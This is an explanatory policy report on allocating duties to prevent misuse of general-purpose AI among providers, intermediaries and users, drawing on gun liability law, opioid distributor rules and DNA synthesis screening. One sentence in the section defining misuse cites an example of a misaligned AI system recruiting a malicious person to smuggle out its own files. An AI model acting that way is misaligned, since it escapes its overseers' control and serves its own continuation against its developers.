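# Who should prevent misuse of general-purpose AI: the duties of model providers and users

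## Misuse, the parties to an AI service, and the duties each could carry

A general-purpose AI model can write, program, analyse and answer questions across many fields. Companies sell access to such models mostly over the internet, and some buyers use them to commit fraud, harass people, break into computer systems or work on weapons. The duty to prevent this could rest on the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it), the user (the person or organisation that gives the model its instructions), or both. Legislators have faced the same choice with other dual-use goods (those with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses), such as prescription drugs, synthetic DNA and the ingredients of explosives. The rules for these goods differ a good deal.

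The rules for AI are still forming. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. It argues that such laws work better the more precisely legislators identify the harm and the actor best positioned to prevent it.

### What counts as misuse

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines misuse risk as the risk of harm when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause that harm, against the developer's intent. Using a system here covers making requests of it, modifying it and deploying it.

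This definition excludes accidents. When a model recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, an example from the same plan, nobody wanted the result. A lawyer who files citations invented by a chatbot is careless, but isn't misusing it in this sense. The definition also excludes harm that a model causes unprompted. DeepMind uses the term "misalignment" when a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, makes similar distinctions between misuse, malfunctions and the systemic risks of widespread deployment. In both documents, the categories can overlap. DeepMind gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own files.

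The distinction matters because the remedies differ. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, misuse can occur while a system does exactly what its user asks, so better instruction-following cannot prevent it. The paper represents what a user can do with AI help as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the first two terms inside the brackets are the unaided abilities of the user and the AI. The size of the boost depends on the user's expertise, the task, the model's reliability, the available tools and the restrictions on use. A duty on the provider or the user works mainly through those restrictions.

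### From provider to user

Curl and Rozenshtein trace AI from the chip factory to the end user in seven stages. Four parties usually matter at the moment of misuse. The provider runs the model. A cloud platform may resell access to it alongside rented computing power. An app maker builds a product on the model, such as a coding assistant. The user types the request. The cloud platform and the app maker are intermediaries, and either may be absent. One company can fill several roles, as Google does with its cloud business, its models and its Gemini app, but the roles remain distinct. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the developer who trains a model is not in general the one who serves it to customers.

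The links in this chain are mostly APIs, interfaces through which customers' software sends requests to a model that stays on the servers of the provider or its partner. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explained that this arrangement gives the provider so much control because customers can use the model without having a copy of it. The provider can require a log-in, vet customers, monitor what they do, block offenders, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also approve apps one by one. Shevlane's example is a chatbot whose maker puts every question into a template that steers the model to answer only questions about mathematics. The provider sees those templates and could notice if the app maker loosened them.

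The provider of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Once someone downloads the weights, the provider no longer controls how they are used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can issue a fix but cannot make anyone install it. It adds that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual wrongdoers, but nobody can recall the copies already made. The report also finds it unclear who should answer for the harm when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes. If the user rents machines to run the model, the cloud company still knows who pays the bill, but a home computer leaves no such record.

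### One request through the chain

Suppose a user of a coding assistant asks for working code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The software's maker has announced the flaw and released a repair, but many organisations have not yet installed it. A security engineer needs such code to check whether an employer's machines are still exposed. An intruder needs it to break into someone else's. The two could send the same words. If the app maker buys its model access through a cloud platform, the knowledge of each party would typically look like this:

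| Party | Identity and payment | Content | Purpose | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own | All of it | Known | Known |
| App maker | The user's account and card, sometimes an employer | The whole conversation and any attached files | Whatever the user states or the files suggest | Activity inside the app |
| Cloud platform | The app maker's company and its bill | Text in transit, within the limits of contract and privacy law | Little or nothing | Volume of traffic |
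| Provider | The app maker, or only the cloud platform | Text that reaches the model, if the contract permits inspection | A guess from the text | Further requests through the same app |

The provider has the most tools. It can train the model to decline, filter the text going in and out, and monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning. It can also log the exchange or shut off the account. But all of these rely on the text and the account history, which might not reveal whose machines the code is for.

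The app maker is closer to the user and can ask for the purpose, verify an employer, or leave this kind of work out of its product. The cloud platform can check who the app maker is and cut it off at once, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. Doing so would also cut off every honest customer of the app. Checks on individual users are harder at this level. Ansari observes that know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks must perform, suit the few large customers who rent machines to train models. API traffic, however, consists of vast numbers of small requests, many generated by software, and inspecting each one directly affects users' privacy.

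The user can prevent the harm by not attacking anyone. If the user works for a company, that company can require authorisation for security tests and keep a record of the prompts and outputs. The owner of an exposed machine, though outside the chain, can also help by installing the patch.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this series of points for intervention the Misuse Chain. They argue that restrictions on the model's capabilities become easier to justify as the potential harm grows and as defence at the other points gets harder. Such restrictions also limit legitimate use, because a provider that refuses the intruder's request will usually refuse the engineer's as well. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

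### Duties before harm and liability after it

Duties that apply before harm, such as checking a customer's identity or holding a licence, bind a party whether or not anyone gets hurt. Liability applies afterwards, when a victim or the state seeks payment. Curl and Rozenshtein place tort law, the civil law of compensation for wrongs, partly in both groups, because the prospect of paying later gives companies a reason to take care now.

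In the example, a screening duty would apply when the request arrives, while liability would apply months later, after the intruder had used the code and the owner of the damaged machines had found someone to sue. The case for acting early is strongest when harm is fast or irreversible. It is weaker when the harm is hard to predict, because a rule written in advance for a technology with so many uses will cover a lot of innocent activity.

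The two approaches also place the burden on different people. Companies pay for compliance and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and must then seek compensation, which is slow and uncertain. The victim may recover nothing if the user is anonymous, lives abroad, or is judgment-proof (too poor to pay for the harm). Curl and Rozenshtein add that, according to research on crime, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. Heavier penalties for misusers would therefore achieve little while few of them expect to be caught.

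### Four ways to allocate responsibility

**The user alone carries the duty.** The law punishes the user who misuses the service and makes that user compensate the victim, and the provider owes the victim nothing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something close to this, shielding participating developers from tort claims over user misuse but keeping their statutory duties. A milder version would have courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

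**Seller-side screening** requires the seller to check customers and orders, and to refuse or report suspicious ones. Shevlane compares this to the screening done by laboratories that make DNA to order, which check orders for dangerous uses. In the example, the provider or the app maker would have to assess the request before the model answered it.

Under **buyer-side licensing**, the buyer must prove eligibility and obtain approval before getting access. The engineer would show a credential once and then work freely, while the intruder would need to forge or steal one. Trusted access programmes, in which providers loosen a model's safeguards for approved users, are similar but voluntary.

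Under **shared liability**, the victim can make both the seller and the buyer pay for the same harm. Each may pay according to its fault, or the victim may collect the whole sum from either. Under a third version, residual liability, the seller pays only what the buyer cannot. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems in certain discrimination cases. The law does not cover misuse, but it shows that a legislature can write such a split into a statute.

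Under shared liability, the amount a provider would owe depends partly on its safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing fault in AI cases, would let a developer escape liability when a user deliberately circumvents robust and reasonable protections. Manufacturers are already expected under product liability law to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, which limits this defence. Requests for attack code are plainly foreseeable, so a provider with no safeguards against them could hardly rely on this defence.

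Legislators can combine these allocations. A country might license buyers of the most dangerous capabilities, require screening for everyone else, and still let victims sue.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The usual test for choosing among the parties comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, considers the most important book on tort theory in half a century. Under this test, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose a certain kind of misuse causes $100,000 of damage, and either an identity check by the app maker would stop it for $5,000 or a filter at the provider would stop it for $20,000. Making the app maker liable gives it a reason to spend the $5,000, whereas a liable provider may spend four times as much for the same protection.

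"Cheaply" covers more than the price of a filter. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* lists three kinds of cost in Calabresi's scheme: injuries together with the effort of avoiding them, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of administering the system. Counted this way, a filter that costs little to run is still expensive if it turns away thousands of honest engineers.

For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein think the test may point to the user, who chooses whether to do harm. They concede that identifying the cheapest avoider is often contested. Misuse also poses a particular difficulty, because an intruder who could easily avoid the harm will not be deterred by a judgment that nobody can enforce. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking instead at each actor's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. An anonymous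 intruder can prevent the harm but may lack the resources to remedy it, while a large provider has the resources and some ability to prevent the harm.

Economic analysis also gives reasons not to place every duty on one party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that Calabresi's test can go wrong when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows the other's costs, because they cannot predict whom a court will hold responsible. Providers and app makers could easily be in that position, each assuming the other runs the better filter.

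### Prevention and displacement

The allocations can be compared by how much misuse each one prevents and how much it displaces, or shifts to a supplier or product outside the rule. Curl and Rozenshtein warn of displacement in markets that new suppliers can enter easily, because rules that bind only established firms may push activity towards less scrupulous ones. Researchers who study illegal drug markets use a related measure called pass-through, which is the fall in total supply after a supplier closes, as a share of what that supplier would have sold.

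Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 requests for attack code, and 50 of them come from intruders. If 30 of those intruders get equally good code from an open-weight model, the refusals have prevented 20 misuses, displaced 30, and turned away 950 legitimate requests. If the open-weight model's code is worse, the refusals have done somewhat more good, because some of the 30 displaced attacks will fail or take longer. A provider can easily count its refusals, but the other figures are much harder to obtain because it seldom learns which users were honest or where the rest went next.

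## The case for holding the user alone responsible

The 950 honest engineers turned away in that example are central to the case for leaving the duty with the user. Supporters of this view start by arguing that attack code does no damage until somebody runs it against another person's machines, and that the user makes that decision. The US gun industry has made the same argument for decades against plaintiffs who want it to pay for shootings. In a statement the Miami Herald carried in June 2026, Mark Oliva of the industry's trade association compared blaming gun companies for crimes to blaming the brewer Anheuser-Busch and the carmaker Ford for drunk driving. Senator Mike Crapo objects to lawsuits that "bankrupt lawful businesses for crimes they did not commit", as quoted in *Cornyn, Senate GOP Colleagues Introduce Bill to Increase Protections for Firearms Industry* (2026), from Senator John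 Cornyn's office.

The argument is stronger the more lawful uses a product has. When a product has thousands of ordinary uses, the seller can infer almost nothing from a sale about what the buyer intends. The user always knows the purpose, and can avoid misuse without guessing at anyone's motives or turning anyone away. Under Calabresi's test, the user is therefore the party who can most easily prevent misuse, by a wide margin.

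A provider that is liable for its users' misuse will also restrict everyone. Suppose the provider earns 10 cents on each of the 1,000 requests, the code is worth $200 to each of the 950 honest engineers, and the 50 intruders would do $50,000 of damage in total. Answering every request would produce $190,000 of benefit and $50,000 of harm. But a provider that is liable for the damage and cannot tell the two groups apart would refuse every request, because it would earn only $100 and owe $50,000. It could instead charge everyone a little over $50 a request. These engineers would pay that, but many students and volunteers could not. The danger of over-restriction is therefore greatest where honest users gain a lot from a service and pay little for it, as with most chatbots.

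### What the contracts say

Providers' contracts already put the responsibility on users. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the perspective of a customer in the European Union. They archived 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and used them to answer 59 questions about each service. Two annotators coded each service independently, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms settled the 86 disagreements between annotators.

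All six services made the user solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules, and liable for both, particularly when third parties complain. No provider accepted liability for either. All six could suspend or terminate an account for a violation, but none specified which violations would lead to which penalty.

Pandit and colleagues think this allocation of responsibility is unworkable. An output depends on what the user typed, the model, and hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, and none of the six explained how a user could control the result. That criticism is strong when a user gets a forbidden output by accident, but weaker for deliberate misuse, where the user wanted the output and worked to get it.

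The contracts also bind only the parties to them. A person who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud never accepted the provider's terms and can still sue the provider. At most, the terms may help the provider recover the money from the user afterwards, if the user can pay.

Providers usually list forbidden uses in an acceptable use policy, which they make binding through their terms of service or, for an open-weight model, through the licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 prohibitions, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14.

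The penalties are modest, typically a cap on requests or a closed account. Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and that enforcement was difficult. Strict enforcement could also block researchers and beneficial uses. So the contracts show that providers want users to be responsible, but they are poor evidence that making users responsible prevents misuse.

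### The gun industry's statutory shield

US law has gone furthest towards user-only responsibility with firearms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) traces the 2005 act of that name to a wave of lawsuits by cities and shooting victims. Chicago, for instance, sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors in 1998, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance whose costs fell on the city's police and hospital. Congress responded by barring most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns over harm from a third party's criminal misuse. The act leaves room for:

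- suits against a person convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime
- claims of negligent entrustment (handing a gun to someone evidently dangerous) or of negligence per se (carelessness shown by breach of a safety law)
- suits over a knowing violation of a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns, where the violation was a proximate cause of the harm
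- claims for breach of contract or warranty
- product liability claims over defects in design or manufacture
- enforcement actions by the US Attorney General.

Lawyers call the exception for violations of sales and marketing law the predicate exception, and most of the litigation has turned on it.

Senator Larry Craig, the act's sponsor, said that the suits defied common sense and did nothing to curb gun crime. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that a company is ordinarily liable for its own negligence even when someone else is liable too, and that no other industry had such an immunity. Opponents also doubted that the industry was in danger, since it had been involved in only 57 of about 10 million tort suits over a decade. According to the Congressional Research Service, the economist Mark Gius found in 2024 that the act had increased the production and sale of handguns, with little effect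 on long guns. That finding fits the claim that liability restricts supply, but it does not show how many of the extra handguns went to people who misused them.

State legislatures have since found ways around the shield. In 2021, New York passed a law that allows suits against gun companies that lack "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent illegal use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to the law in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won't Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026). Stempel (2026) reports New York's claim that at least nine states have written laws to fit the predicate exception. Also in June 2026, Cornyn and 15 other Republican senators introduced a bill that would override such laws and award legal costs to gun companies that successfully claim immunity.

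### Two Supreme Court cases on helping a wrongdoer

Suppliers that no special statute shields still get some protection from the general law on aiding and abetting. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism law that covers anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies knew that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. It also said they recommended ISIS posts to likely sympathisers and removed too little.

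The test came from an older case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. It requires that the person the defendant helped committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To judge whether help was substantial, courts look at the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, and the defendant's presence, state of mind and relationship to the wrongdoer. The Supreme Court read the test and these factors as a way to identify conscious and culpable participation.

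The Court ruled unanimously against the family. The family had adequately alleged that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies were generally aware of their role in its activities, but not that they knowingly and substantially assisted this attack. The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and the Court called their failure to remove it "passive nonfeasance". It found that they had no duty to cut off customers after discovering illicit use of the service. Even if such a duty existed, the Court added, breaching it would not have made the companies accomplices to the attack.

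*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico sued seven US manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, alleging that 70% to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes had come from the United States. It accused the companies of supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers, failing to control their distribution networks, and designing and marketing guns to appeal to drug cartels. To get past the 2005 act, Mexico used its predicate exception, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

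The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Under her test, a supplier is usually liable only if it actively helped with specific wrongful acts. Routine business that incidentally helps criminals is rarely enough. A merchant who knows that some customers will misuse the goods becomes liable only by taking further steps to promote the crime, as a mail-order pharmacy once did by urging a doctor to buy morphine.

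The Court held unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged anything of the kind. Mexico identified no particular illegal sale and named no rogue dealer. The manufacturers sold through independent distributors and, by Mexico's own account, treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. The models that Mexico said appealed to cartels were legal and popular with ordinary buyers. Both this case and *Taamneh* ended at the pleading stage, so no court heard evidence on what the companies knew or how cheaply they could have stopped the misuse.

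### How far the shield reaches AI

In March 2026 the Court reasoned similarly about copyright when it overturned a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had received more than 163,000 infringement notices over two years (Jones Day, *ISPs Off the Hook*, 2026). Cox would have been liable only if it had encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* suggests that this reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services. If so, a company selling a model built to write malware would be exposed to liability, while the provider of a general assistant would have a good defence.

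The analogy with AI is imperfect. Social media companies carried content that ISIS had written, whereas a model writes the attack code itself in response to a particular request. A gun maker can't monitor or control a gun after selling it, but a provider that serves a model through an API handles every request and can stop at any time. The cases also concern complicity, which is harder to prove than negligence, and gun companies needed an act of Congress to protect them from most negligence claims.

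The White House asked Congress for something comparable in March 2026. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* summarises the proposal as barring states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the gun industry's liability shield, but notes that states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, considers the cases that remain unclear. If a model with weak safeguards writes working attack code, a court could treat the damage as the user's crime or as the result of the provider's poor design, and the proposed shield would apply only in the first case.

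Other politicians, however, want to make AI developers more liable. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers as well as users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

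### Users who cannot pay

The threat of damages deters only people who have assets to lose. An intruder who owns $2,000 and does $100,000 of damage can lose no more than $2,000 in a lawsuit, and the victim bears the other $98,000. This shortfall is the starting point for economic models in which the seller pays the part of the damages that the buyer can't afford.

It also explains why victims sue suppliers. The family in *Taamneh* could legally have sued ISIS, but they sued three of the world's largest social media companies instead. The gunman who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 died at the scene. Families of his victims sued Remington, the maker of his rifle, over its marketing, and the Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed under the predicate exception. The families settled with Remington for $73 million in 2022. Suing a supplier doesn't guarantee payment either,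 since Remington had declared bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020.

Defenders of user-only responsibility can answer that under criminal law, an intruder too poor to pay damages can still go to prison. The state pays for the investigation, and it can prosecute an attempt before anyone suffers a loss. This is a good answer on deterrence, at least for offenders whom the police can identify and arrest. It does little for the victim, because an intruder who cannot pay damages cannot pay court-ordered restitution either.

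### Users who cannot be found

Criminal law has more trouble with users who are anonymous or in countries that will not extradite them. Suppose an intruder expects a 1% chance of being caught. A $100,000 penalty then deters about as much as a certain loss of $1,000. Raising the penalty to $10 million would bring the expected loss up to $100,000, but few intruders could pay $10 million. Longer prison terms do not depend on wealth, but they also deter less when capture is unlikely.

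Gun tracing shows that a sales record can fail to identify the culprit. The Congressional Research Service cites federal data on US-sourced crime guns recovered in Mexico between 2017 and 2021. The known first buyer still had the gun at the time of the crime in only 0.1% of cases. The other guns had probably passed through straw buyers (people who buy on behalf of someone else), the black market or thieves. AI accounts can also be bought for someone else, sold on the black market or stolen.

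To hold a user responsible, investigators need records that only the provider or an intermediary can keep, such as who opened the account, how they paid and what they asked. A provider with no duty to victims has less reason to collect these records. Holding users responsible in practice may therefore require some duty on the provider, even if only to verify identities and keep logs.

### Harms too large to punish

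Legal penalties may not deter a user from causing the worst harms, even if the user is certain to be caught. Almost no individual could pay for a billion dollars of damage. Someone who plans to kill a hundred people already faces the heaviest sentence available, and may expect to die in the attempt.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit AI developers' liability for severe harms. According to Quartz (2026), these are the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic supported a rival bill with a public safety plan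 and incident reporting.

SB 3444 would protect merely careless developers in cases where penalties on the user are weakest. Its supporters could point out that preparing a catastrophe is already a crime, so prosecutors need not wait for one to happen. But someone has to notice the preparations, and the provider may be the only other party that sees them if they consist largely of questions to a model.

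## The case for making the seller screen

Legal scholars call a party in that position a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud that depends on their signature by refusing to sign the false accounts. Making accountants liable for their clients' frauds turns them into what Kraakman called "de facto cops on the beat".

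Gatekeepers are not the main authors of the wrong, and usually not its main beneficiaries, so liability for them needs a justification of its own. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, sets out Kraakman's conditions:

- punishing the wrongdoer directly is impractical or ineffective
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene
- the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost
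- the gatekeeper can reliably prevent it.

AI misuse meets the first condition whenever the user is anonymous, abroad or penniless. It probably meets the second too, because a provider that earns 10 cents on a request and bears none of the resulting damage has little financial reason to check the request closely, although the risk of bad publicity gives it some.

The other two conditions are harder to satisfy. Detecting wrongdoing takes a lot of effort if honest and dishonest requests look alike. Prevention fails if the wrongdoer can turn to a gatekeeper who is less vigilant or easier to corrupt. Gatekeeping therefore works best when the wrongdoer needs something specialised that few people supply. Hu wants to make individuals gatekeepers for other people's personal data. Hu admits that a black market in stolen data weakens the case, but replies that individuals can still keep some data out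 of that market by securing what they hold and refusing to deal with likely wrongdoers.

A gatekeeper can withhold its approval, as auditors do, or report suspicious activity, as banks mainly do with transfers. US drug distributors have to do both, and the government has spent more than 50 years working out what those duties involve.

### The duty on drug distributors

Distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them in bulk to pharmacies. Some of these medicines, such as the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone, are addictive and can kill in high doses. The law therefore tries to prevent diversion, the movement of a legally supplied good into illegal use.

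The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) says it puts much of this work on sellers because methods of diversion keep changing and sellers are best placed to know their customers. In its proposal for new rules (Federal Register, 2020), the agency said it could not cut off "drug pushers operating under the patina of legitimate authority" entirely by itself.

**Registration.** Distributors of controlled substances must register with the DEA, which can revoke the registration if their operations are not in the public interest. The agency considers a distributor's controls against diversion, compliance with state and local law, drug-related convictions and past experience with these drugs. Buyers need registration too. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a distributor that does not know whether a buyer is registered to make a good-faith inquiry before selling. The DEA told distributors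 in 2006 that they could not rely on a buyer's valid registration and ignore suspicious circumstances.

Manufacturers and distributors report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs every quarter to a DEA database called ARCOS, identifying each buyer by registration number. The reports are due by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends, so the DEA may not learn of a sale in early January until mid-April. By then it is too late to stop the shipment, though the DEA can still use the reports to spot trends.

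Each distributor must design and operate its own system for finding suspicious orders, which include orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from a normal pattern. The law sets no numerical thresholds, and DEA guidance from January 2023 explains that neither the statute nor the regulations limit how much a pharmacy may order. Many distributors set their own thresholds, but they decide whether to have them and at what level.

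A drug distributor that discovers a suspicious order must report it to the DEA. Pillard (2017), in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, called this requirement "a relatively modest one" because the distributor passes on only basic information. The DEA can then combine reports from every point in the supply chain.

A distributor that receives a suspicious order must also either decline to ship it or investigate and ship only if it finds that diversion is unlikely. The DEA set out this requirement in a 2007 decision against Southwood Pharmaceuticals, which had kept supplying hydrocodone to internet pharmacies after officials warned that the pharmacies were probably breaking the law. The regulation on suspicious orders doesn't mention shipping, so this part of the duty rests on the DEA's decisions and on the general obligation to maintain effective controls.

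### How Masters lost its registration

Masters Pharmaceutical supplied pharmacies across the United States. In 2008 the DEA accused it of filling suspicious hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled the following year, paying $500,000 and promising a new compliance system.

The system began with a computer program that tracked how many doses of each controlled drug a customer had ordered in each of the previous six calendar months. The highest monthly total became the customer's limit for that drug. If orders in any 30-day period exceeded the limit, the program held the most recent one. If a pharmacy's busiest month had been 10,000 doses, for example, an order for 8,000 would go through, but the program would hold a second order for 3,000 two weeks later. It also held orders that came more often than usual or departed from the customer's normal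 timing.

Employees then had to investigate. Masters's written protocol told them to:

1. call the pharmacy and ask for an explanation
2. verify the explanation independently and document it
3. obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month
4. check the order against the customer's whole file, including notes from site visits.

On those visits, staff looked for signs of black-market trade, such as a long queue at an odd hour or several cars with out-of-state plates. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, Masters could ship the order. Otherwise it had to refuse the order and report it.

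The DEA later found hundreds of held orders that Masters had neither investigated nor reported. Employees deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered the hold. This may have limited how much oxycodone those pharmacies received, but it also kept the DEA from learning that they had tried to buy unusual amounts.

Even when employees called, they accepted weak explanations. City View pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and nobody recorded their names or asked how many residents they had. Medical Plaza said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors' specialties called for powerful opioids. Employees often noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but did not resolve their doubts or tell the DEA about them.

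The DEA began proceedings to revoke Masters's registration in 2013. The administrative law judge thought that Masters had to report an order only if its staff found that diversion was likely, and on that standard found just one failure. The DEA's acting head rejected the standard, reasoning that suspicion requires far less evidence than likelihood. Once the program had held an order for its unusual size, frequency or pattern, the order was suspicious until somebody dispelled the suspicion. The agency revoked the registration, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in June 2017.

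The lower standard makes screening more practical. A distributor only has to notice something unusual and either explain it or report it. It doesn't have to establish that a pharmacy is breaking the law, which it might be unable to do from a warehouse in another state. An honest pharmacy may lose a sale or wait for an investigation, but it doesn't have to prove its innocence in court.

Masters also argued that size, pattern and frequency were the only grounds for suspicion. The court disagreed because the regulation says that suspicious orders "include" these types, which makes them examples. The DEA had relied on other signs as well:

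- At the Drug Shoppe, customers paid cash for 85% of their controlled prescriptions.
- Medical Plaza bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was unclear how the pharmacy made a profit.
- Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told Masters that controlled drugs made up 30% of its prescriptions, although its own records showed almost 70%.

Masters's reading would have allowed a distributor to keep quiet about a customer it knew was diverting drugs, as long as the orders were of normal size. A limit based on a customer's own history has a similar weakness, because a pharmacy that has supplied the black market from the beginning will have a high limit and may never exceed it.

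### The rule after Masters

In 2018, Congress wrote the duty to report suspicious orders into a statute. The statute's definition of a suspicious order is expressly not limited to size, pattern and frequency. Congress also told the DEA to set up a central database, and in a 2024 presentation the DEA told distributors to report suspicious orders there.

The DEA's 2020 proposal would have given distributors two options for a suspicious order. A distributor could refuse the order and report it at once, or take up to seven calendar days to investigate it before shipping. If the investigation dispelled every suspicious circumstance, the distributor could ship the order without reporting it, but would have to keep a record of the investigation. Otherwise, it would have to refuse the order and report it.

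In July 2026, the regulation still didn't contain these changes and required distributors to inform their local DEA office. The proposal also doesn't appear in the Department of Justice's *Withdrawal of Rulemaking Actions* (2025), which lists 54 abandoned rulemakings. The duty to report is therefore settled law, but the seven-day limit had not yet taken effect.

A legal duty to screen orders did not ensure good screening. The suspicious-order rule dates from 1971, yet between 2007 and 2012, according to the Federal Register notice, wholesalers shipped 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia, where 1,728 people fatally overdosed on the two drugs. Some distributors had no system for finding suspicious orders, and others relied on rigid formulas. Still others sent the DEA a list of excessive purchases at the end of the month, after they had shipped the drugs.

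Kraakman's second condition helps explain this. A distributor made a sale by filling a suspicious order and risked losing a customer by refusing it. The DEA therefore had to create an incentive to refuse, through the threat of revocation and penalties such as the $80 million that the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay in 2013. The number of suspicious-order reports rose after the DEA introduced online reporting, though that doesn't show whether enforcement reduced the total supply of drugs.

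### Synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order learns more from an order than a pill supplier does. The customer sends the genetic sequence, which describes the product, whereas a pill order shows the quantity but not who will take the pills. Almost all DNA orders are for ordinary research and medicine, but a few could help somebody make a dangerous virus or toxin.

The company first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones, so a specialist may have to review a match to judge whether the order is dangerous. The company also checks the customer's identity, institution and reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory could have a good reason to buy a sequence that the company should refuse to sell to an unknown buyer with a home address. If doubts remain, the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

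Much of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to check both sequences and customers. US government guidance from 2023 recommends the same two checks. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that framework.

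The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act, which won't be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Export controls and laws on dangerous pathogens already bind suppliers in all three places, but they cover only particular materials and don't impose a general duty to screen.

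Tests of compliance have found it uneven, with some suppliers filling orders that they should have stopped.

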